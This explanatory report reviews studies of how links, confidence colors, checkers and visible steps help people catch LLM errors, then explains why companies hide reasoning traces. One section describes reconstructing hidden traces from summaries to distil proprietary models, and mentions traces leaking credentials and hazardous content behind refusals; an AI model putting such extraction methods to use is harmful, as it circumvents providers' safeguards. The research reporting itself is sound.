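Chatbots usually show links instead of whole passages, so users have to decide whether to open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

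| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. The wrong answer tends to sound more plausible than the right one on such questions.

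Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. In the regression, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so discrimination between the two improved by 16 points. If all the judgments are treated as independent, this improvement has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 6-point improvement with explanations is within its margin of 9, so it could be chance.

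With both links and confidence marks, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well as with links alone, but they accepted more wrong answers. Which display is better depends on the model's accuracy. Theta was right half the time, and people were right most often with links alone (52.6 percent of the time). If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 74 percent of the time with both and 69 percent with links alone.

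Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. Participants opened a link in about 26 percent of the cases where they could.

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Links offered but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

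People who opened a link were much better at judging the answers, but they chose whether to open one and may have been more careful anyway. They also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. They still accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some may have skimmed the page or failed to find the relevant sentence, which a retrieved passage would have shown them.

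The links also made people more confident on questions that Theta got wrong. On those questions, average confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 out of 7 with the answer alone to 5.43 with links.

The experiment favored links in another way. Kim and colleagues got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT to defend the wrong answer, but they got the links separately, from the AI search engine Perplexity. A reader who opened a link would therefore often find a page that contradicted the answer. In an ordinary chatbot, a wrong answer may come from a page with the same error, and opening that page would only make the answer seem right.

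Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Contradictions also helped people reject ChatGPT's wrong verdicts in Si and colleagues' experiment. When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict, 41 percent of their stated reasons were that the explanation contradicted itself.

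Readers can see that 213 is about half of 430 without any outside knowledge, yet most people still accepted the answer. The comparison is based on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers.

### Colors based on the model's own probabilities

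Links leave it to the reader to decide what to check. A colored mark can point to a particular number or sentence, and the cheapest way to produce one is to use the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, did this for people comparing cars:

1. GPT-3 writes an answer, and the software records the probability of each token.
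2. The software finds every measurement in the answer. For "47.2 cubic feet", it looks up the probability of "47".
3. If that probability is 50 percent or less, the software highlights the measurement in red. Otherwise, it highlights it in green.

An earlier experiment by the same team had shown the need for a warning. Ninety people compared sport utility vehicles to find which had more cargo space for its length, using either ordinary web search or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per comparison, compared with 3.4 for those with web search, and were about as accurate on easy comparisons. In the last comparison, GPT-3.5 often gave a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them folded down. Ninety-three percent of the people with web search chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the AI tool.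 None of the people misled by the AI tool asked it about that measurement again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

The second experiment divided 120 people into three groups, who saw red and green marks, red marks only, or no marks. All three did well on two easy comparisons. On a third, where GPT-3 tended to be wrong, accuracy was:

- **No marks:** 26 percent
- **Red marks only:** 53 percent
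- **Red and green marks:** 58 percent

Both improvements were statistically significant. The marks helped mainly by getting people to ask a follow-up question. Among people who first asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up on the hard comparison, and 5 of 24 did on an easy one. Without marks, 2 of 19 did so on either comparison, and all 19 got the hard one wrong.

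These are large gains, but the conditions were close to ideal for the marks. Spatharioti and colleagues had put the true measurements in GPT-3's prompt for every question except the first one about the hard comparison, so correct figures usually had high probabilities and errors had low ones. Anyone who asked again also received the correct figures, whereas an ordinary model might repeat its mistake. Few correct figures were marked red, so the experiment does not show how much time people would lose to false warnings or whether they would start to ignore the marks.

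Token probabilities give a useful warning only if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the figures with a probability of 0.8 are right. Spatharioti and colleagues caution that they are often poorly calibrated, and that training a model on people's preferences can make this worse. The error in their first experiment shows how a model can be confidently wrong. If most of the text a model learned from gives a car's cargo space with the seats up, the model may give that figure a probability of 0.95. The software would then mark the figure green, even though it answers a different question from the one the user asked. Marks based on how much a claim varies across samples, like those in RELIC, would not flag this error either.

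Green marks can mislead people even when the probabilities are well calibrated. If the cutoff is 50 percent, a figure with a 51 percent chance of being right is marked green, though it has a 49 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of an error also grows when a comparison depends on several figures. Comparing two cars by cargo space and length takes four measurements. If each has a 90 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, all four will be green, but the chance that all four are right is only about 66 percent (0.9⁴).

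These probabilities are not always available. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. They also cite a study of programmers in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code the model had assigned a low probability.

A label for the whole answer is simpler but gives the user less to act on. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues showed each person one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some people saw a confidence label, a percentage (85 for high confidence and 30 for low) or icons for sources. The researchers wrote these labels themselves rather than basing them on a model's probabilities or a checker's findings. The labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but these effects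 disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Chatbot users often never learn this, so a misleading label could go uncorrected. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever label they saw.

### Marks from a separate checker

A checker that compares the answer with outside evidence can catch errors even when the model assigned them a high probability. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested how useful such a checker might be in ordinary office work. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the experiment, which involved 140 Accenture research staff, according to Fortune (2024).

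The staff wrote two summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group got the draft unmarked. A second saw possible errors in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of things the prompt had asked for but ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple marks on text that matched the prompt and other sources. The researchers presented these marks as the work of a tool that Accenture might develop, but produced them with a mix of software and human judgment. The experiment therefore shows how people might respond to a good checker, but not how well an existing one works.

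People without marks missed 31 percent more errors than people with them on the first summary and 10 percent more on the second. The marks made a bigger difference for omissions:

| Marks in the draft | Omissions found | Extra time, first summary | Extra time, second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% | 61% |

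Marking the text that was probably correct slowed people down without helping them find more omissions. It may have given them more colors to interpret on passages that needed no work. The increase in omissions found is also less surprising than it looks, because the blue list showed people exactly what was missing.

The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article does not give separate results for them, so we can't tell whether marks elsewhere made people overlook these errors. It also does not report how often people deleted correct statements marked in orange. In all three groups, the finished summaries were 60 to 80 percent identical to ChatGPT's draft. The marks changed how many errors people caught but had almost no effect on people's sense of which errors to look for, and no significant effect on their trust in AI tools.

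Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found nearly the reverse, with less trust but no measurable change in what people did. PaperTrail is a working system for researchers who ask questions about scientific papers. Its checks run separately from the answer, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handles much of both:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini extracts individual claims from the papers. The software then finds supporting sentences, using a cosine similarity of more than 0.75 as the test.
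2. When a user asks a question, Gemini answers it and then breaks the answer into claims.
3. Gemini matches these with the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question.
4. The screen shows matched claims on teal cards and relevant claims that the answer left out on red ones. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

PaperTrail can therefore reveal omissions, unlike ordinary citations, which are attached only to what the answer includes. The checker can also make mistakes. In a test on biomedical abstracts, its method for extracting claims found 88 percent of the claims that people had marked.

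Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler one already had citations, and clicking on a sentence brought up the source text. Each task was to improve a 300-word AI draft about four papers on Mars missions in roughly 20 minutes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − words changed ÷ words in the longer version

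The count leaves out common words such as "the". Changing 50 words of a 200-word draft would give a reliance of 0.75, and changing nothing would give 1.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant. Trust fell by 0.54 points, or 0.44 times the typical spread between people (about 1.23 points). Researchers usually consider an effect of this size (d = 0.44) small to medium.

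Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for why people trusted the model less but didn't edit more. Learning a crowded new interface may have distracted them from the writing. They may have trusted PaperTrail for being open about the model's faults, even as they trusted the model less. The display may also have reassured some people and alarmed others, and the effects canceled out. More generally, Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that people fall back on quick judgments when checking takes effort, especially if they never find out whether their corrections were right.

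The participants' comments mostly support the explanation about effort. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one reported depending on the AI more because of the time limit. An answer with its cards took about 90 seconds to appear, and the researchers excluded another 12 people, some because the delays had kept them from using the system properly. Nobody was paid or had a stake in the text, and people might edit more if the paper were their own.

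The measure of reliance could also have missed an improvement. Nobody had counted the errors in the drafts, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues could not tell whether people corrected more of them with PaperTrail. A person who checks a sound paragraph and leaves it alone gets the same score as one who never reads it. If a 200-word draft contained one false number, someone who found and fixed it would score 0.995, almost the same as someone who changed nothing.

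## Partial results in spreadsheets and data analysis

PaperTrail's users had to compare each claim with a scientific paper. A calculated figure can be easier to check. When a model writes a formula or program to calculate a total, an interface can show the value after every step. These partial results belong to the calculation itself, unlike the text of a reasoning trace.

### An error that appears before the total

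Suppose a manager asks for the month's wage bill. One sheet lists full names and hours, and another lists last names and hourly rates. The generated program splits each full name at the spaces and uses the first word as the first name and the second as the last name. It then looks up the rate for that last name, multiplies it by the hours and adds up the results. With invented figures, the steps look like this:

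| Full name | First name | Last name | Rate | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Lopez | Ana | Lopez | $20 | 10 | $200 |
| Ben Okoro | Ben | Okoro | $25 | 10 | $250 |
| James Lee Carter | James | Lee | $22 | 10 | $220 |
| **Total** | | | | | **$670** |

The correct total is $750, because Carter's rate is $30. The program took "Lee" as the last name and found the rate of a colleague named Lee, who did not work that month. The $220 wage and $670 total both look normal. But anyone who compares the last-name column with the full name can see the mistake without understanding the formula, so this step meets Fok and Weld's verification condition. In a sheet with 5,000 employees, the user would also need a way to find the row.

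### ColDeco

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *COLDECO*, describe an Excel add-in that helps with both problems. In their example, a user wants a column of people's initials, and the model writes a program that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. It works for nine of the 11 people but leaves a gap for the two who have no middle name. ColDeco offers three aids:

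- **Descriptions** explain each generated column in plain language.
- **Helper columns** show the partial results. The software splits (first + middle) + last into two parts, first + middle and last, and gives each its own column. Another click splits first + middle again. The user can then see that the gap starts with the missing middle initial and spreads from there.
- **Summary rows** reduce a long table to a few examples. The software tags each value as missing, empty, true, positive or one of a few categories, and groups the rows that have the same tags. It shows one row from each group and the group's size, here nine and two.

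Summary rows would not pick out James Lee Carter in a long payroll, because his row contains ordinary text and positive numbers, like all the others. They would help if the company employed nobody named Lee, because the lookup would then fail.

Twenty-four people each judged four generated programs, with up to seven minutes per program. The two simpler programs were correct, and the two more complex ones failed on a few rows. Everyone had descriptions and summary rows for all four programs, but helper columns for only two.

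When the program was correct, people gave the right diagnosis in 43 of 48 cases. When it was faulty, they were right in 20 cases, wrong in 12 and ran out of time in 16. One faulty program was supposed to mark popular or highly rated television shows. With helper columns, 2 of 12 people diagnosed it correctly, 6 were wrong and 4 ran out of time. Without them, 7 were right, 3 were wrong and 2 ran out of time. This difference was not statistically significant, and people did about equally well with and without helper columns on the other faulty program.

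Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that the television program was too complicated for the time available. Its fault lay in the last of a chain of conditions, and users had to expand the columns four times to reach the relevant values. The researchers tentatively conclude that people could diagnose such programs without a time limit. But every participant had a time limit, and the 12 wrong diagnoses came from people who had finished within it. The study also had no group without ColDeco, because the researchers assumed that using it would be better than having no tool.

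Participants rated the usefulness of the values in helper columns 4.5 out of 5 on average, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Summary rows scored 4.6, although some participants never understood them. Eighteen of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience, so typical spreadsheet users might find the tool harder to use.

### Co-audit

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses ColDeco as a case study for a broader proposal. It defines co-audit as checking an AI system's response with the help of a tool. The check can end with the user being satisfied, finding a mistake in the response, or realizing that the request itself was wrong.

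Their other case study is a tool that translates generated code back into short steps the user can edit. For a request to calculate average monthly sales, one step might be "Column sales divided by 12". A user whose data covers only nine months can see that 12 is the wrong number and change it.

Gordon and colleagues also advise against relying on a language model to check its own output. They cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It replied that they were, and a judge later fined the lawyer for submitting invented cases. They warn that people could rely too much on co-audit tools as well. The proposal came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft and reports no experiment, but its principle that a tool should save users more time than they put into it can be tested.

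### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. A person can accept the answer, solve the problem alone or use the AI's explanation to check the answer. The explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the most attractive option.

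If checking always reveals the right answer, a simplified version of the argument is that checking pays when

chance that the answer is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking.

If an AI system is wrong one time in five, checking an answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a correct answer earns 50 cents, and up to a fifth of a cent when a correct answer earns 1 cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some also saw the AI's path, which always went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

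| Change in the task | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the path in a small or medium maze (10×10 or 25×25) | No clear effect |
| Highlighting the path in a large maze (50×50) | Lower |
| Giving the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Higher in medium and large mazes |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer | Lower |

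People with written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same path as the highlighting, but following them step by step was a lot of work. In the large mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall, so it did more than make them suspicious. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people.

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation by letting them give up part of a 100-credit reward to get one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

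Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes too, but the results did not match this prediction. They suggest afterward that these mazes were not hard enough. The account predicts the direction of the effect better than the level of difficulty at which it begins.

It does offer a plausible explanation for ColDeco's results. An empty cell is as easy to spot as a path that turns blue, while a value hidden under four layers of helper columns is harder to find. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used ideal explanations, in which every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. They caution that real AI systems do not provide these, and that open-ended tasks may have no single right answer.

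### Checking an analysis from a description

Business users often receive an analysis as a written account instead of a set of values. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals accounts of eight flawed AI-written analyses. Each account described the methods and results but left out the code. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings and offered a $6 bonus to the three best performers.

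Participants caught no flaw consistently, and some serious flaws went unnoticed. Many of the flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays. When asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the accounts into clear steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. Only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance. On four other tasks, people found more flaws when they were shown the alternatives.

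Some participants wanted to see concrete data. One analysis reported a mean squared error (the average of the squared forecasting errors) of 133,936,095, which is hard for a reader to interpret. Its square root, about 11,600, can be compared with weekly sales, and a chart of predicted and actual sales would be clearer. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The surveys did not test whether partial results would have helped, and they provide no false alarm rate because every analysis was flawed.

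Other studies suggest that seeing an assistant's steps helps people understand an analysis. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) had 84 people work with a prototype analytics assistant. Displaying its reasoning improved representational fidelity, the extent to which users get complete, clear, correct and meaningful information. In the statistical model, the display affected task performance indirectly, through representational fidelity. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference in scores.

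*Effective use of open data portals for social good* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2026) tested an assistant for Texas government data with 223 residents of the state. Reasoning steps again helped people interpret the data, but adding a catalog of the raw data lowered representational fidelity, perhaps because it overwhelmed users. Letting users choose when to see explanations may also help. In an experiment with 96 people, *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) found that explanations opened on request took less mental effort than automatic ones, and that lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance.

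Visible steps can also make people trust an answer more. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes LinkQ, which turns questions into queries to a database of linked facts. One participant trusted its answer about who won Wimbledon in 2019 after watching it find the matching entry and build a query. This was a sensible way to check that LinkQ had looked up the right event, but people may trust an answer just as much when the query contains a mistake they cannot recognize.

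### Wrong assumptions that give plausible values

Partial results are most useful when an error produces a strange value, but a wrong assumption may produce only ordinary ones. In *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that users have trouble telling apart charts that look correct but come from different analyses. Their example task is to chart the share of renewable electricity in the five countries with the highest carbon dioxide emissions, using data from 2000 to 2020. "Highest" could refer to a single year or to the whole period. The two readings may select different countries, but both give a tidy chart with five lines.

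*DAComp* (2025), a test of AI agents that analyze data, includes a case where an agent left out two required data sources. The agent analyzed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which made all its later results invalid, even if its arithmetic was correct. Showing the number of records would help only a user who knew how many to expect.

In another case, an agent calculated a simple average price when the task required one weighted by revenue. Suppose a company earns $900 from a product priced at $10 and $100 from one priced at $100. The simple average is $55, but the weighted average is

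(10 × 900 + 100 × 100) / 1,000 = $19.

Every price and revenue figure on the screen would be correct either way. The user has to know which average the question calls for.

An agent can reveal some of its assumptions by asking the user about them before starting work. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a Plan Mode for an Excel agent. Plan Mode asks clarifying questions and then presents a plan of up to seven steps. Users can edit the plan, or run only the first few steps and inspect the result. Twenty-four people used Plan Mode for one task and an agent that starts work immediately for another.

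Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 changed the first plan and 6 ran part of it to see a partial result. Most preferred Plan Mode, although the finished workbooks were much the same. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, had no correct answer, so the study could not count errors. The results suggest that people are more willing to answer a question about what they want than to search a plan for a wrong assumption.

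### More steps than anyone will read

When an agent works for a long time, users can miss even errors that are easy to recognize. If one of 200 steps is wrong and a user checks 20 at random, the chance of checking the faulty step is 10 percent. The absence of an error message is not much reassurance, because a program can run successfully and still calculate the wrong thing. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long analyses, counts such programs as wrong and distinguishes new mistakes from those carried over from earlier tasks.

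*Agentic Dashboards* (2026) raises a similar concern about dashboards whose charts an agent rearranges as the user works. A filter might update one chart but not another, yet the dashboard could still look correct. The paper calls for tests of whether experts notice such errors and can recover from them without rebuilding the analysis.

An agent's intermediate outputs sometimes show that its next analysis would be invalid. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) required agents to stop or change course when a check showed this. For example, measuring how well a manufacturing process stays within its limits makes sense only if the process is stable. In 216 of 234 attempts at one group of tasks, agents calculated this measure even after a chart had shown that the process was unstable.

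Across the benchmark, agents made 548 errors by failing to stop or change their approach. In 174 of these (32 percent), the agent correctly reported the failed check in its trace before the invalid analysis. A knowledgeable user could have stopped the agent there, and an interface that displayed only failed checks would spare that user from reading the rest of the trace. It would not expose the 111 errors where the agent relied on a wrong value for the check, or the 82 where it did not calculate the check.

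## Why companies hide reasoning traces

When an agent's trace records a failed check, users can step in only if they can see that part of the trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw traces of their commercial reasoning models and provide at most a summary. Users can still read the full traces of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### OpenAI's decision about o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released previews of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning trace, but developers using the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API) saw neither the trace nor a summary.

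OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning traces (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). It wanted to check the traces for signs of misbehavior, and argued that this works only if the model has not been trained to make them presentable. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean keeping other companies from training their own models on the traces. OpenAI's current documentation is more direct, and describes some limits on reusing hidden reasoning as "safeguards against distillation".

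The user-experience argument has some support, since a raw trace can take most of an hour to read. Even *What Is Reasoning* (2026), a developer's blog post that laments the hiding of traces, accepts that their length and confusing style are a good reason to separate them from the answer. But this only justifies showing a summary first, since a company could still let users click through to the original, as ReTrace did. The other two reasons must explain why companies don't offer that option.

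### What the companies show in late 2026

The companies' documentation describes what developers receive, and each developer decides what end users see. OpenAI's documentation covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's *Thinking* covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's guide covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

| Models | Raw trace | Summary | Reasoning the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
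| OpenAI's commercial models | Never | On request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organization | All of it |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Never | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | All of it |
| Google's Gemini models | Never | On request | All of it |
| Open-weight models | Always available to whoever runs the model | Not needed | Depends on who runs the model |

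End users can see a summary of the model's reasoning only if the developer requests one. Anthropic recommends leaving the summary out of products that don't display it, because the answer then starts to appear sooner, though the price stays the same. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it.

Anthropic also offers a setting, still in testing, that hides the reasoning of agents working through many steps but displays short notes between their actions. In one example, the agent writes that the program never refreshes an expired login token, and says it will now edit the file responsible. A user who knows the program could object at that point. However, the models write fewer notes at higher effort settings and in long chains of actions, where users would have the most to keep track of.

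Anthropic and Google used to show more of their models' reasoning. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* describes an early reasoning model that could return its thoughts to developers. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a 2025 version of its documentation, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace. Customers who needed the full trace from the later Claude 4 models had to contact Anthropic's sales team.

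DeepSeek had meanwhile shown R1's full trace to all its users. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 newsletter article, describes this as a hugely popular feature that pressured Western companies to do the same. The pressure does not seem to have lasted, given what Anthropic and Google did next.

Hiding an open-weight model's trace would achieve little, because anyone who runs the model can read the trace. Users of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, have full access to its reasoning, according to *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

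### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. A developer collects questions, such as thousands of math problems.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves each answer along with the trace, if it is available.
3. The student reads a question and assigns a probability to each token of the saved text in turn.
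4. Software adjusts the student's weights so that those tokens become more probable.
5. The developer tests the student on new questions.

Step 4 reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question and all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token in the teacher's text adds 2.30 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 if the student gives it 0.5. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the student toward writing what the teacher wrote.

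Suppose a question asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The answer is −1/3. A student model trained only on the answer learns to write "−1/3" after this question, which won't help with the next one. A reasoning trace shows how to compute the two vectors, (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), set −4(k − 3) equal to 10(2k + 2), and solve for k. The same steps solve any problem of this kind, and a student model that has learned to write them out can use each result to compute the next.

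Some of the benefit of training on reasoning traces may not depend on what the steps mean. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered most familiar kinds of problems correctly.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a student model improves when its training data includes reasoning traces. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions, with and without the traces. They chose R1 because its traces are public. The table gives the percentage of test problems each student solved.

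| Test and student | Before training | Trained on answers | Answers and summaries | Answers and reconstructed traces | Answers and real traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and math (JEEBench), Qwen | 28.3 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Science and math (JEEBench), Llama | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Math (MATH500), Qwen | 71.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Math (MATH500), Llama | 42.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
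| Programming (LiveCodeBench), Qwen | 28.9 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench), Llama | 13.1 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

In five of the six rows, training on real traces beat training on answers alone by 7 to 22 points. The exception is Llama on programming, where every kind of training lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mathematical style of the traces did not suit those problems. Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's scores on all three tests. Even with real traces, Qwen's score on MATH500 hardly rose, probably because its developers had already tuned it for that test.

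### Does hiding the trace prevent copying?

The results for reconstructed traces suggest that hiding the real ones gives only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to take a question, its answer and a summary, and write plausible reasoning that fits them. The reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match the teacher model's, as long as a student model can learn from it. On JEEBench, Qwen's gain over training on answers and summaries was about 60 percent as large with reconstructed traces as with real ones.

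Summaries made the reconstructions more useful. Qwen scored 36.3 percent on the same test with summaries and 29.7 percent without them. A company that wants to prevent distillation therefore has a reason to keep its summaries vague or provide none, which gives users less help in checking an answer.

Hiding traces also protects a company less when good traces are available elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model with hidden traces. Qwen scored 43.7 percent on JEEBench after training on reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, the same as after training on R1's public traces. A copier would therefore have gained nothing on this test by using OpenAI's model, which is about as capable as R1. Hiding traces gives more protection to a company whose model is well ahead of the open ones. These experiments used small students and at most 25,000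 questions, so they are weak evidence of how a large laboratory would fare.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1, according to Asimov Addendum. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that several competitors had run large-scale distillation campaigns against its models. Outsiders can't easily check these accusations. When Anthropic made its accusation, it was already replacing the traces of its newer models with summaries. If the accusation is right, the summaries did not stop distillation, although they may have made it slower or less effective.

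### Private and unsafe text

A trace can also contain information that the company or its customers don't want users to see. Many products send the model a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that is hidden from the user. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to offer a 5 percent discount and go up to 20 percent only if the shopper threatens to leave. The final answer would offer 5 percent, but the trace might mention the 20.

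*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports 367 pieces of personal data and 182 passwords or other credentials in 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from publicly shared work sessions. That is fewer than two private items per thousand blocks, but a single leaked password can do a lot of damage. The paper also found, in separate tests, that traces could contain hazardous information even when the visible answer was a refusal.

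Private information is a weak reason to hide traces from the users whose sessions produced them, because users can remove a password before publishing a session only if they can see it. Hazardous content is a better reason, because showing the trace would defeat the purpose of the refusal. A company could withhold only the hazardous passages, and Anthropic already replaces some parts of its models' reasoning with unreadable blocks for safety reasons. But a company that releases millions of traces a day would release some hazardous passages that its filter missed.

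### What extra answers cost

Displaying a trace takes almost no extra computing, because the model has already written it. A summary takes a little more. Additional candidate outputs are the expensive kind of intermediate output, because the model has to generate each one from the beginning:

cost of n candidates = n × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of sending 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, or about 1.7 cents per question. The model's list prices were $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. RELIC compares a main answer with 20 further samples. At the same price per answer, those 21 answers would cost about 36 cents per question. A service that handled a million such questions a day would pay about $364,000 daily instead of $17,000. A company that runs its own model would pay less than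 list price, but its costs would grow in the same proportion.

If the price per token fell to a tenth, the 36 cents would fall to less than 4. Twenty-one answers would still cost 21 times as much as one, though, and a company might prefer to spend the savings on a stronger model. The company could also generate the extra answers only when a user asks for them. If users asked for 20 more on 5 percent of questions, the total cost would double instead of rising 21-fold.

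OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work on each request but returns only one final answer, so customers pay for work they don't see. If that work includes complete alternative answers, OpenAI could show them without any further computing.

Developers can also produce candidates themselves by sending the same prompt several times, but they have less control over the results than they used to. Anthropic's newer models reject any change to the temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary. From the API version of October 21, 2026, all its models reject requests that set the temperature at all.

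### Objections from developers and researchers

Willison objected on the day of o1's release that developers would pay for tokens they could not read. Developers still pay for these tokens, and OpenAI's models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them on a problem. OpenAI suggests that developers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when they start experimenting. If the model reaches the token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

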